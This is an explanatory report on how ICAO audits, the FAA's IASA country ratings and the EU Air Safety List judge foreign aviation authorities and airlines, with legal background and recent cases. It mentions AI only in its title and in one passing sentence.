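# Enforcing Air Safety Standards Through Market Access: the FAA's IASA Programme, the EU Air Safety List and Their Use as a Model for AI

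## How states share responsibility for air safety, and when they may refuse foreign airlines

International air safety is based on the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a treaty signed in Chicago on 7 December 1944 and usually called the Chicago Convention. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that now has 193 member states and sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airlines. Each state licenses and inspects its own airlines against those standards, and other states normally accept the documents it issues. A passenger who boards a Kenyan airliner in Paris therefore relies mostly on Kenyan inspectors.

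This system works only as well as the authority in the airline's home country, and ICAO has no power to ground airlines. The United States and the European Union have therefore set up their own schemes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates other countries' oversight under its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme (IASA), and the EU publishes a list of airlines that it bans or restricts. A 2023 proposal would apply the method to artificial intelligence. Both aviation schemes depend on when one state may legally refuse an airline that another state has declared fit to fly, a question the treaty answers only in part.

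### Who does what

ICAO's standards are in 19 annexes to the Convention, which contain thousands of provisions. The ICAO Council, a body of 36 member states, adopts an annex by a two-thirds vote. The annex then takes effect, usually within three months, unless a majority of all member states objects.

Airlines answer to national law, not to ICAO. In Article 12 of the Convention, states promise to keep their flight rules as close as possible to ICAO's and to prosecute people who break them. ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017) defines "safety oversight" as the work by which a state makes sure that the people and companies in its aviation industry obey its safety laws. Oversight is therefore distinct from safe flying, since a careful airline can operate under an incompetent authority. A good authority can also have a careless airline under its supervision, though this should not last long.

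ICAO divides oversight into eight "critical elements". In its manual, the first five are what a state has to set up, and the last three are how it puts them to use. They are easiest to follow through an example, such as a country that wants to let a new airline fly abroad.

The country first needs an aviation law (element 1). Among other things, the law has to let an inspector enter the airline's hangar and read its maintenance records, and let the authority suspend the airline's certificate. The country also needs detailed operating regulations under that law (element 2), with a procedure for amending them so that, for example, its rule on tracking aircraft changes when ICAO's standard does. It then needs an authority with defined duties, a budget and enough staff (element 3), which in practice means paying inspectors enough that the airline does not hire them away. Those inspectors need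 qualifications and regular retraining (element 4), because someone who checks airworthiness has to keep up with the aircraft in the fleet. They also need written guidance and tools (element 5), such as a checklist for observing a pilot's flight test and judging whether the examiner ran it properly.

Before the authority issues an airline an air operator certificate, the document that permits commercial flying, it checks that the airline has a working system for controlling its flights (element 6). It then keeps inspecting the airline, both on a schedule and at random (element 7). When an inspector finds a fault, the authority records it, sets a deadline, checks that the airline has fixed it, and fines or suspends the airline if it has not (element 8).

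Many states are missing some of these pieces. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, puts at 45 per cent the share of states that do not make sure their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified staff. More than 55 per cent have not fully carried out training plans for the technical staff who oversee flight operations. Some 45 per cent have yet to finish a full programme for checking airlines that already hold certificates, and about 40 per cent have no procedures for stepping up penalties when an airline leaves a known fault alone. The report also gives average scores for each element, as the percentage of audit questions on which states satisfied ICAO:

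| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system and functions | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing, certification, authorisation and approval | 69.4 | 74.0 |
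| 7. Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 |

States are best at passing safety laws and worst at making airlines fix safety problems. They are also noticeably better at issuing certificates than at monitoring the holders afterwards. Judging a country by its laws alone would therefore overstate how well it oversees safety.

### What an ICAO audit measures

ICAO has audited states' oversight since 1999, and by the start of 2025 it had reached 187 of its 193 members. The auditors work from a standard set of "protocol questions", 790 of them in the edition that they used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and one of eight subject areas, such as aircraft operations or accident investigation. If the evidence does not show compliance, the auditors record a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". The state's overall score,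 which ICAO calls effective implementation, is a simple fraction:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that satisfies the auditors on 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70 per cent. The global average at the end of 2024 was 68.67 per cent, up from 62.47 per cent ten years earlier, across 159 states.

The formula counts every question equally, so a missing form can lower a state's score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO partly makes up for this with a second score, based only on priority questions that bear heavily on operational safety. Scores also change considerably between audits. Where ICAO compared a state's latest audit with its previous one, 50 results had risen, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of 15.34. ICAO takes this as a sign that auditing helps, and it may be right. But more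 than four in ten results fell, so an old audit is a poor guide to how a country oversees its airlines today.

ICAO treats the most serious audit findings separately from a state's average score. A "significant safety concern" arises when a state lets the holder of a licence or certificate keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. A typical case would be an authority that has certified airlines without checking them properly and lets them keep flying. The warning concerns the state's oversight and does not necessarily indicate a problem with any particular airline, because ICAO does not audit airlines. ICAO refers travellers to national and regional authorities for advice on whether to fly with a given airline.

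ICAO then does little more than give the technical details to the state concerned, which has to report on how it is fixing the problems, and to all other member states, so that they can take whatever action they consider necessary. Impactpool's *ICAO*, a profile on a careers site, reprints the organisation's description of its work, which compares ICAO to Interpol, which is not an international police force, and says that ICAO cannot close a country's airspace, shut down routes or condemn airlines for poor safety. Governments never gave it those powers and kept control of their airspace, including the power to turn an airline away.

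### The legal grounds for refusal

Article 1 of the Convention recognises that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, a scheduled international service may fly over or into a state's territory only with that state's permission, and the airline must keep to the terms of that permission. Governments grant this permission mostly through bilateral air service agreements, in which each lets the other's airlines in.

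Without Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, a state could refuse any foreign airline for any reason or none. The article requires a state to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that another member issues, provided that the issuing state's requirements for them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" that ICAO has set. Otherwise, every country on a long-haul network would have to inspect every other country's aircraft and examine its pilots.

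Article 38 of the Convention allows a state to depart from a standard if it finds the standard impracticable or thinks it needs a different rule. The state must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. Other states may still refuse its certificates if its rule falls below the minimum standard, because Article 33 only requires them to recognise certificates issued under rules that meet the minimum. ICAO credits just over 60 per cent of audited states with an effective system for identifying and reporting their differences, so the absence of a reported difference is weak evidence that a state complies.

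The bilateral agreements add a procedure for handling safety concerns. The FAA's overview of its scheme, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, quotes the safety clause from the American model agreement. Either party may request consultations about the standards the other maintains for its crews, aircraft and airlines. If the other party does not correct the problems within a reasonable time, the first may suspend, limit or revoke the permissions of the other party's airlines. It may act without consultations only if the other party "is not maintaining and administering" the standards and immediate action is essential.

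Read literally, Article 33 concerns only whether a state's requirements are good enough, so a country with excellent regulations and no inspectors might claim to comply. The bilateral clause, by using the verb "administering", also covers whether the state applies its requirements.

### The DC-10 and *British Caledonian v. Bond*

On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago lost its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing. The pylon tore through hydraulic and electrical lines, and a set of slats on the wing, which help it produce lift at low speed, retracted. The crew could not know about the damage and slowed down, as pilots normally should after losing an engine. The left wing stalled, and the crash killed all 271 people on board.

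The FAA ordered inspections of the DC-10 on 28 May and stricter ones the next day. Investigators then found that some mechanics had been using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as one unit, against the manufacturer's advice, and that a misalignment of a fraction of an inch during refitting could crack the mounting. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, at first grounded only the aircraft that had undergone the forklift procedure, and that critics pressed for a complete grounding. On the evening of 5 June, the FAA confirmed that two more American Airlines DC-10s had cracks, which the first inspections had missed. At 2:20 the next morning, Bond suspended the DC-10's type certificate, the approval of its design, which grounded every American-registered DC-10. Later that day he issued Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40, which barred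 foreign-registered DC-10s from US airspace.

At first the FAA's ban caused little dispute, because many foreign governments had suspended their own certificates. The Europeans then worked out a joint programme of inspection and maintenance, which a meeting of 14 nations and 13 airlines in Zurich approved on 18 June, with three FAA observers present. The next day Britain put its DC-10s back into service under the programme, and other European states did the same, but the FAA kept its ban. At a meeting in Paris on 25 June, the Europeans protested that Article 33 obliged the United States to accept their certificates, and that Washington had offered no evidence that their requirements fell short of ICAO's minimum. British Caledonian Airways went to court two days later, and Lufthansa, Swissair and Balair followed. The FAA lifted both the ban and its own suspension on 13 July, 24 days after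 the British had lifted theirs.

The case went ahead anyway because the judges thought that the same thing could easily happen again and be over before any court could rule. The D.C. Circuit's *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond* (1981) rejected every ground the FAA had offered for the ban. An American statute required the FAA to act consistently with the country's treaties. The court held that Article 33 was "self-executing", meaning that it bound American officials without any further act of Congress. Under that article and the bilateral agreements, a state may question another's judgement that an aircraft is airworthy only on the ground that the other state did not observe the minimum standards when it issued the certificate. Bond had never made that finding. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that the FAA did not dispute the foreign governments'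 compliance, and said that it had only "reserved" the point in case its other arguments failed.

One of those arguments relied on Article 9, which lets a state close its airspace temporarily in an emergency. The court read the article as allowing a government to keep all aircraft out of an area when conditions on the ground make entry dangerous or intrusive, but not to exclude one type of aircraft that it distrusts. The safety clause in the bilateral agreements allowed immediate action only for certain failings, and the FAA had not alleged any of them. The judges understood why an agency would avoid accusing a friendly government of neglect, but wrote that it must make the accusation if it wanted to rely on it.

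The FAA's best argument was probably that the foreign certificates rested on the American approval of the design and lost their basis without it. The court left open whether this argument could ever succeed. It failed here because there was no evidence that the foreign governments had relied on that approval, and because the British authority had asked for further evidence, including fatigue tests that the FAA did not require. A state that simply copies the designer's certificate might have a weaker case.

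The ruling is American law and binds no other government, but its reading of Article 33 is a guide for any state that wants to keep out foreign airlines on safety grounds. Under that reading, a general worry about an aircraft, even a reasonable one twelve days after a terrible crash, is not enough if the home state has investigated the concern and recertified the aircraft. The receiving state may ask whether the home authority does its job to ICAO's standard. IASA, which the FAA formally established in 1992, assesses this for whole countries rather than individual airlines.

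### One state judging another

It is awkward for one state to judge another's safety oversight. The United States and Ghana, for example, are equal parties to the Chicago Convention, which does not make either the examiner of the other. A government with a large market can also call a rival's oversight poor when its real motive is commercial or political. *Coercive Diplomacy in the Skies* (2022), a commentary published by the American Branch of the International Law Association, describes states that use selective flight restrictions to exert pressure, with alleged security concerns as a pretext, and argues that some of these restrictions break the Convention.

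The main reply is that someone has to judge. Article 33 makes recognition conditional, and the condition has no effect unless someone may check whether it is met. ICAO can report that a state falls short but cannot act on the report, so it sends its findings to other governments so that they can. The receiving state also judges by a standard that both sides have accepted, not by its own. Under the model agreement, it must normally consult the other state first, and that state has the same right to judge it. Under *British Caledonian*, the FAA, at least, must also say openly that a foreign authority is failing, which gives that authority a specific finding to contest.

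This seems a good answer to the charge that such judgements are illegitimate in principle, but a weaker answer to concerns about fairness. Each country has the same right to exclude the other's airlines, yet losing access to the American market hurts a small country far more than losing access to the small country's market hurts the United States. Governments also have little means of appeal. The ICAO Council can hear disputes between member states, but it has handled only about ten of any kind in eighty years. For most governments that receive a bad verdict, the practical course is to fix the problems the assessors found and ask them to come back.

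## The United States programme that rates other countries' aviation authorities

On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The FAA had relied mostly on Colombia's aviation authority to supervise the airline and its crew. By mid-1991 the FAA was working on a way to check such authorities itself. According to its internal order *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016), the agency made trial visits to 12 countries whose airlines were seeking permission to fly to the United States, then formally set up IASA in August 1992.

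A crash by one airline therefore led to a scheme that judges only governments, in line with the ruling in *British Caledonian*.

### How the rules changed

The FAA began publishing its results in September 1994, in three categories. Category 1 was a pass, Category 2 was "conditional" and Category 3 was "unacceptable". Two-thirds of the authorities assessed in the first round had failed to meet the standard. The Department of Transportation decides whether a foreign airline may sell flights to the United States. In October 1995, it explained how it would use the ratings when airlines from countries in the lower two categories asked to expand.

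In May 2000, the FAA merged Category 3 into Category 2. This simplified the scheme but made it less informative, because the list no longer separates an authority that nearly passed from one that barely functions. The FAA kept one small distinction, an asterisk beside the 2 for countries that had no flights to the United States when it assessed them.

By 2013, some ratings were so old that the FAA no longer trusted them. Under its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), the FAA removes a country from the list if none of the country's airlines has flown to the United States or carried an American airline's code for four years, and its aviation authority has had no significant dealings with the FAA in that time. The country then needs a full new assessment before its airlines can resume either service. In 2022, the FAA cut the period to two years, arguing that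 an old Category 1 rating could give travellers a false sense of safety and an old Category 2 rating could be unfair to the country. It has since suspended that change, so the four-year rule applies again.

Congress wrote IASA into the U.S. Code in May 2024. Until then, the FAA had run the programme under the Chicago Convention, the bilateral agreements and its own policy statements. The law now requires the FAA to regularly assess any country whose airlines fly to the United States, carry an American airline's code, or want to do either. If a country does not correct a problem, the FAA may withhold, revoke or place conditions on its airlines' permission to operate. The FAA may do this "notwithstanding" its statutory duty to act consistently with international agreements, the duty British Caledonian successfully invoked in 1981.

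A foreign airline would probably find it harder to win the same argument in an American court today. The change may matter little in practice, because a Category 2 rating already includes the finding that the FAA failed to make in 1979.

### From an application to a rating

The process normally starts when an airline applies to the Department of Transportation for "economic authority", the commercial permission to fly to the United States or to carry an American airline's code. The department then asks the FAA whether the airline's home authority is capable of doing its job. Some governments have asked for an assessment much earlier, before they had an airline with the right aircraft, or any airline. Since 2022, the FAA's position has been that it will wait for an application before assessing an unrated country.

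Before the visit, the FAA asks the foreign authority to fill in the checklist that its assessors will use. The checklist, published on the FAA's website, groups ICAO's standards on crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness under the eight critical elements. Filling it in is voluntary, but an authority that answers honestly will find many of its own gaps before the assessors arrive.

The visit usually lasts a week. The team has a leader, specialists in flight operations and maintenance, and an aviation lawyer. Each specialist goes through the checklist with local officials and examines a sample of records, and the team asks further questions wherever something looks wrong. The team usually also visits one or more airlines, but only to see how the authority deals with them. If the authority's files show that an inspector found a maintenance fault in March, for example, the airline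 should be able to show when it heard about the fault and what it did. The FAA can also skip the visit and rate a country entirely from other information it considers reliable.

Back in the United States, the team writes a detailed report, which the FAA shares with the foreign authority and other parts of the American government. If the report contains no findings of non-compliance, the country gets Category 1. If it contains any, the FAA has 90 days from notifying the country to request and open "final discussions". There, the two sides go through the findings one at a time. The authority presents evidence of what it has fixed since the visit, and both sides sign a record that marks each finding as open or closed. The authority can therefore correct problems before any failure becomes public.

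When a country passes, the FAA sends the Department of Transportation a favourable recommendation. The department grants the airline economic authority, and the FAA issues "operations specifications", a document setting the terms on which the airline may fly to the United States.

When findings remain open, the FAA informs the Departments of Transportation and State, notifies the country, publishes its name and briefs two committees of Congress. By law, it must also recommend what the country should do to comply. Under the 2022 policy, which is now on hold, each downgraded country would also get a corrective action plan, with deadlines that the two sides would set at a virtual meeting. Under a slightly looser replacement that the FAA proposed in 2024, the FAA would supply an outline for the foreign authority to record what it has to fix and by when. A Category 2 country may ask for a reassessment,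 and a plan showing what it has fixed is one way to prove that it is ready.

The week in the country is only a small part of an assessment. According to *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (EconoTimes, 2026), the FAA audited India's authority from 25 to 29 October 2021, held consultations in April 2022 and carried out further reviews that July and September. It confirmed India's Category 1 rating on 12 April 2023, more than 17 months after the audit.

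### One failed element is enough

A country must satisfy all eight critical elements to get Category 1, and failing one of them means Category 2. ICAO's audit score is more forgiving, because a country's strengths make up for its weaknesses. Take a country that satisfies ICAO on 95 per cent of the questions for seven elements, but on only 40 per cent for the eighth, the resolution of safety issues. If each element had the same number of questions, its overall score would be:

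(7 × 95 + 40) ÷ 8 ≈ 88 per cent

That is almost 20 points above the world average, yet the country would very likely end up in Category 2.

There is a good case for this strictness, because the elements depend on one another. Excellent laws and well-trained inspectors achieve little if nobody makes airlines fix the faults inspectors find. But the result is crude, because a country with one serious gap gets the same rating as a country with eight, and travellers and partner airlines cannot tell them apart.

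It is also unclear how serious a deficiency must be for a country to fail. The FAA's policy statements set no threshold, and on a strict reading a single open finding would be enough. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists five kinds of deficiency: missing laws, an authority without the expertise or resources for the job, untrained staff, poor guidance for inspectors, and thin records with weak surveillance. The sentence above the list requires only "one or more" of these, which matches the FAA's other documents, although a capitalised "AND" before the last item could suggest that a country must have all five.

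### What Category 2 does

After a downgrade, a country's airlines may continue any existing flights to the United States at their current level while the FAA inspects them more closely, but they may not expand or change those services. If the country has no flights to the United States, its airlines may not start any.

Both cases have an exception for a "wet lease", in which an airline hires another airline's aircraft and crew. The airline supplying them must be American, or must come from a Category 1 country and have permission to serve the United States with its own aircraft. The exception makes sense because an authority that the FAA trusts then supervises the aircraft and crew.

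FAA inspectors impose these limits using the form in *OpSpec A008, IASA Category 2 Operational Restrictions, Operational Control, Aeronautical Weather* (2025). The form has a table where the inspector enters each route the airline may fly and how often. If an airline has ten daily flights to New York when the FAA downgrades its country, the inspector would enter ten, even if the airline had been planning an eleventh.

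| What the airline wants to do | Whether it may |
|---|---|
| Keep its ten daily flights | Yes, with closer FAA inspection |
| Add an eleventh with its own aircraft and crew | No |
| Add an eleventh on a wet lease from an eligible airline | Yes |
| Move one of the ten flights to Chicago | No, because the form fixes routes as well as numbers |
| Replace an old aircraft with a newer model | No |
| Bring in an aircraft of the same model while one is in maintenance | Only with written FAA approval |
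| Fly over the United States on the way to Canada | Yes, and the flight does not count towards the ten |

The airline also cannot obtain new special approvals that depend on its home authority, such as permission to land in very poor visibility. Its competitors from the United States and Category 1 countries face no such limits, so they can add flights if demand on the route grows. A freeze can therefore have little effect in the first month but reduce the airline's market share considerably after a few years.

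The loss of code-shares is often the more immediate effect of a downgrade. According to the FAA's overview, existing code-shares stay at their current level and new ones are forbidden. In practice, the FAA has been stricter. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own codes. A foreign airline can still put its code on an American airline's flight, whatever its country's rating, because the FAA supervises that flight anyway.

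The freeze is hard to justify purely as a safety measure. If an authority cannot oversee eleven flights a day, it presumably cannot oversee ten. The FAA can answer that its own inspectors watch the remaining flights, and that it may stop an airline immediately if it sees a danger. The law then also requires it to tell the Secretary of State, who may issue a travel advisory. But two countries with identical failings are still treated differently if only one had airlines already flying to the United States. The freeze seems to work mainly as pressure on the foreign government. It does not disrupt existing travel and trade, and delay becomes more damaging the longer the freeze lasts.

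A Category 2 rating does not affect an airline's domestic flights or its flights to third countries. The assessors do not look at airport safety, security or air traffic control. The FAA worried in 2022 that the public took its ratings as a judgement on every airline in a country, and it has twice tried to reword the definitions to prevent this.

### The 2022 changes and their suspension

Until 2022, the FAA had given little public explanation of how it chose which Category 1 countries to reassess. It set out its method that September in a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the American government's official journal. At least once a year, and whenever new safety information arrives, FAA experts review each country on the list for five groups of risk factors:

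- **Links with the United States.** These include existing or new flights, and existing or new code-shares.
- **Governance and safety culture.** Warning signs include an authority that hires outsiders to do its oversight or leaves known problems unresolved, and airlines that wet-lease aircraft to other countries.
- **The last FAA assessment.** The FAA considers how long ago it took place and whether anything since then casts doubt on the rating.
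- **ICAO's findings.** The FAA looks for bad audit results and for promises to ICAO that the country has not kept. It also counts it as a risk if the audit information is more than two years old.
- **The FAA's own information.** This ranges from inspections of parked aircraft to complaints from other authorities and inquiries from Congress.

The policy statement gives no weights for these factors, so an outsider could not use it to predict which country the FAA will review next. Some factors, such as the number of flights, measure how many Americans a failure would expose rather than how likely a failure is. That is reasonable in a programme meant to protect American travellers, but the FAA may therefore scrutinise a country with many flights more closely than one with a worse authority and a single weekly flight.

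The same policy introduced an informal warning. The FAA could privately tell an authority about its concerns and ask for talks, and would begin a formal reassessment only if the talks failed, though it kept the right to skip this step.

Under the new process, the FAA would impose two penalties before any assessor had visited. Once it had told a country about its concerns and picked it for reassessment, it would freeze the number of flights the country's airlines operated to the United States and the use of American airlines' codes on their flights. It would also stop accepting approvals that the country's authority issued under a bilateral aviation safety agreement. Such agreements let two authorities rely on each other's technical approvals instead of repeating the work. The wording left it unclear whether the penalties began with the informal warning or only with the formal notice.

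The freeze addressed a real problem. More than a year can pass between a notice and a rating, as India's case shows, and in that time an airline can add flights that the FAA already has reason to worry about. The FAA also wrote that the measures would free it from outside pressure to delay. But a country's airlines would have lost the right to add flights because of a risk analysis that the country could not see, and it would have had no findings to answer. The airlines would have faced much of the effect of a Category 2 rating while the country still officially held Category 1.

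In August 2024, the FAA suspended the whole policy after what it called "inquiries and questions" about the changes. It said the public should be able to comment before the changes became permanent, but did not say who had asked or what they objected to. The replacement it proposed the same day drops both the automatic freeze and the automatic refusal of approvals. A country under reassessment would instead appear on the list as "Category 1*". The FAA would use the asterisk to inform travellers that a reassessment had begun, and stressed that it would not indicate a known safety problem or any restriction on flights. The proposal would also remove the asterisk from Category 2 and give a country at least 15 days to study the written findings before final discussions.

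The FAA would keep its power to limit flights or change a rating immediately if it learned of a danger. It could still impose a freeze, but it would have to decide to do so each time. Comments closed on 16 September 2024, and the FAA has apparently not issued a final version.

A public asterisk may itself be a penalty, though at least one that everyone could see. Airlines, insurers and journalists would probably treat it as a sign of trouble, whatever the FAA said it meant.

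### What auditors have examined

Few outsiders have checked how well the FAA does this work. *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, came out three months after IASA's formal launch. It covered the assessments, the supervision of airlines from countries that failed, and the FAA's action on safety concerns. Its general verdict was its subtitle, "Increased Oversight of Foreign Carriers Needed", but it came too early to judge whether the ratings were consistent.

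GAO's next relevant audit, *Aviation Safety* (2005), examined a related programme that reviews the safety of American airlines' foreign code-share partners, and compared that programme's methods with government auditing standards. There appears to be no later public audit of IASA itself.

So nobody outside the FAA has shown whether two teams would give the same country the same rating. The 2024 law requires methods that ensure "transparency and repeatability", and proper training for the assessors. The FAA publishes its checklist and its ratings, but when a country fails, the law obliges it to publish only the country's name, not the findings against it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the FAA meets the law's requirement, because without the findings they cannot compare a country that failed with a similar one that passed.

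Staffing may also be a constraint. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026) reports testimony from Mitch Behm, the Department of Transportation's deputy inspector general, that the FAA has too few inspectors to complete all its required safety inspections. The agency sometimes uses video for inspections that would usually be done in person. Behm was describing the FAA in general, and the shortage may or may not extend to the small group that runs IASA.

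The workload is considerable, though. The FAA visited India in 2015 and 2021, and another visit is due in 2026. If it visited every authority on its list about that often, it would need to make 15 or more visits a year, each with a specially trained team and months of follow-up. It can reduce the load by relying on other sources for some countries, but it then knows less about them.

### The current ratings

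The FAA's latest list, dated 18 April 2025, has 84 entries, 80 of them in Category 1. The four in Category 2 are Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority, which covers Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. Fewer than half of ICAO's member states appear on the list. Most of the others presumably have no airline that flies to the United States or operates flights under a US airline's code, so the high pass rate does not measure safety oversight worldwide.

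When EconoTimes checked the FAA's results page in mid-November 2026, it had not changed since 23 April 2025, but the FAA has continued its assessments. *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) reported on 1 October that the FAA had finished a five-day assessment of Kazakhstan, which is not on the list. A Category 1 rating would clear the way for Air Astana, the country's largest airline, to fly to the United States.

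India has more to lose from a downgrade. While it was in Category 2, from January 2014 until 2015, its airlines could not expand or change their services to the United States. The FAA planned to review India's aviation authority from 16 to 20 November 2026, according to an unnamed official quoted by the Press Trust of India. As of 15 November, neither government had announced when the results would come out.

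## The European Union's list of banned airlines

Until 2006, each European government decided which foreign airlines to ban, so an airline banned in one country could often still fly to a neighbouring one. On 3 January 2004, a Boeing 737 of the Egyptian charter company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea just after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French. It then emerged that Switzerland had banned the airline in 2002, while France had continued to admit it.

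The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) replaced these separate decisions with a single list that every member state must enforce. By 16 February 2006, governments had to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which airlines they had banned and why. The Commission then decided which bans should apply across the EU, and adopted the first list on 22 March.

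Member states kept some freedom to act alone. If an unforeseen safety problem arises, a state may immediately ban an airline from its own territory, but it must then ask the Commission to update the common list. If the Commission declines to list the airline, the state may keep its ban only for a safety problem that specifically affects that state.

### The grounds for a ban

An annex to the regulation sets out the "common criteria" for a ban. Some concern the airline's own record, including accidents that suggest a deeper problem and deficiencies found in ramp inspections, in which officials check a foreign aircraft while it is parked at a European airport. The Commission also considers whether the airline is able and willing to correct its faults. Late or evasive answers count against the airline, as does a poor plan for fixing a serious deficiency.

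Under other criteria, the Commission looks at how the authority in the airline's home country did in ICAO's audits, whether that authority cooperates with European officials and whether it can enforce the standards. A certificate from a country other than the one where the airline mainly does business is also a bad sign, since the inspectors responsible for the airline may rarely see its aircraft.

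According to the Commission's questions and answers on the list, which EUbusiness reprints, the EU judges airlines against international standards, notably ICAO's, rather than its own rules, which are sometimes stricter. This keeps the list close to the terms of Article 33 of the Chicago Convention. A country that met ICAO's minimum standards but not Europe's would have good reason to object to a ban.

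The criteria have no scores or thresholds, and the Commission decides each case on its merits, whereas under IASA one failed element is enough for Category 2. The European approach lets officials distinguish serious gaps from trivial ones, but it makes their decisions harder to predict. Some of the evidence is second-hand. The Commission uses information from the FAA, and it counts another country's ban against an airline if the ban is based on substantiated deficiencies, so one authority's mistake could influence several others.

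Under the regulation, an "operating ban" can be total or partial. Airlines in Annex A of the list may not fly to the EU at all. Those in Annex B may fly there under conditions. The two airlines now in Annex B, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, may use only specific types of aircraft.

The Commission may ban a single airline or every airline that a country certifies. It can also list airlines that do not fly to Europe, as a warning to people travelling elsewhere. According to the European Commission's overview of the list, a country-wide ban covers airlines the Commission does not know about, so a new airline there is banned from its first day.

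A ban on one airline can grow into a ban on all airlines from its country. The Commission listed Air Tanzania alone in December 2024, and had banned every Tanzanian airline by June 2025. An airline can also earn an exemption from a country-wide ban. The Commission listed all of Angola's airlines in November 2008, but the national carrier, TAAG Angola Airlines, and a smaller company, Heli Malongo, have been exempt since 2019.

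### How the Commission banned Air Express Algeria

The Commission must check at least every three months whether the list needs changing. Member states and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must send the Commission any relevant information, including the results of ramp inspections. Ramp inspectors check things such as the crew's licences, the manuals, the safety equipment and the visible condition of the aircraft, and grade each fault by severity.

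A ramp inspection has to fit into the time between two flights, so inspectors learn little about how an airline trains its pilots or runs its maintenance base. Airlines that never fly to Europe do not undergo these inspections, so for them the Commission depends more on ICAO's audits, accident reports and visits by European experts.

The 2026 case of Air Express Algeria, a small airline that serves the oil and gas industry, shows how the rest of the procedure works. The airline's fleet includes two types of small propeller aircraft and some business jets, according to Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns* (2026). On 2 June 2025, it applied to EASA for the safety permit that non-EU airlines need. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1317 de la Comisión* (2026), the regulation that updated the list a year later, describes what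 happened next.

EASA found that the airline could not prove it had a pilot training programme. EASA refused the permit on 19 December 2025, with eight other findings still open. On 4 March 2026, the Commission told the airline and Algeria's aviation authority that the case would go before the EU Air Safety Committee in May. The Commission chairs this committee, which consists of aviation safety experts from the member states.

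*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/660* (2023) sets out the airline's rights at this point. The Commission must disclose the essential facts and considerations behind a proposed decision and give the airline ten working days to comment in writing. The airline may also ask to address the committee, with its home authority's help. In the 2026 round, the Commission also let the airlines concerned see all the relevant documents.

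These protections are weaker in two situations. If a decision covers more than one airline from the same country, the Commission only has to disclose its case to the authority that oversees them. An airline may then have to rely on that authority, whose own failings are in question, to pass on the evidence. In an emergency, the Commission may impose a provisional ban without first disclosing its reasons, but it must bring the matter to the committee within ten working days.

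At the hearing on 19 May, Air Express Algeria did not dispute any of EASA's findings. It could not explain why it had no training programme or flight training records, and without them it could not show that all its pilots were qualified. The Algerian authority told the committee that the airline had fixed everything else but still had to set up a compliance department, which was due in September. The airline then said its corrections would take until the end of the year, which made the committee doubt how well the authority knew the airline. It also emerged that the airline had already flown several medical evacuations to the EU under the rules for non-commercial flights, although these flights needed the permit.

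The committee unanimously supported a ban. The Commission may not adopt an ordinary update to the list if the committee rejects it by a qualified majority, meaning a majority of governments that also represents most of the EU's population. The Commission adopted the ban on 8 June 2026, less than six months after EASA's refusal.

The Commission could perhaps have gone further. An ICAO audit in February 2025 had found serious deficiencies in how Algeria issued certificates, monitored their holders and resolved safety problems. By the hearing, the Algerian authority had carried out only 12 per cent of the corrective plans it had agreed with ICAO for flight operations, crew licensing and airworthiness. Yet the Commission banned just one small airline and asked member states to prioritise ramp inspections of Algeria's other airlines.

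A country-wide ban would have stopped Air Algérie from flying to the EU, and the airline carries many passengers between Algeria and France. The Commission may have lacked evidence against the other airlines, but a regulator with this much discretion will always be suspected of treating important routes more leniently.

TAAG's treatment in the same regulation raises a similar question. EASA found 16 problems at the airline in April 2025 and 12 new ones in April 2026, and the Angolan authority gave incomplete replies to four formal letters from the Commission. TAAG stayed off the list, under closer monitoring by EASA. The difference may be that TAAG had corrected its most serious fault, while Air Express Algeria had not. Outsiders can debate these decisions because the Commission publishes several pages of reasons. By contrast, when a country fails an IASA assessment, the FAA has to publish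 only the country's name.

### Getting off the list

To leave the list, an airline needs verifiable evidence that it has corrected its deficiencies "in a sustainable manner". If the problem was with the authority, the Commission looks for proof that the authority now inspects its airlines effectively and enforces the rules. In practice, the airline or the authority has to provide this evidence.

Getting off the list can take years. All Armenian airlines have been banned since June 2020. European experts visited Armenia in September 2025, and Armenian officials appeared before the committee that November. They submitted a revised plan in March 2026. The Commission found most of it acceptable but kept the ban because Armenia had not yet fully carried out the plan, and said another visit might follow.

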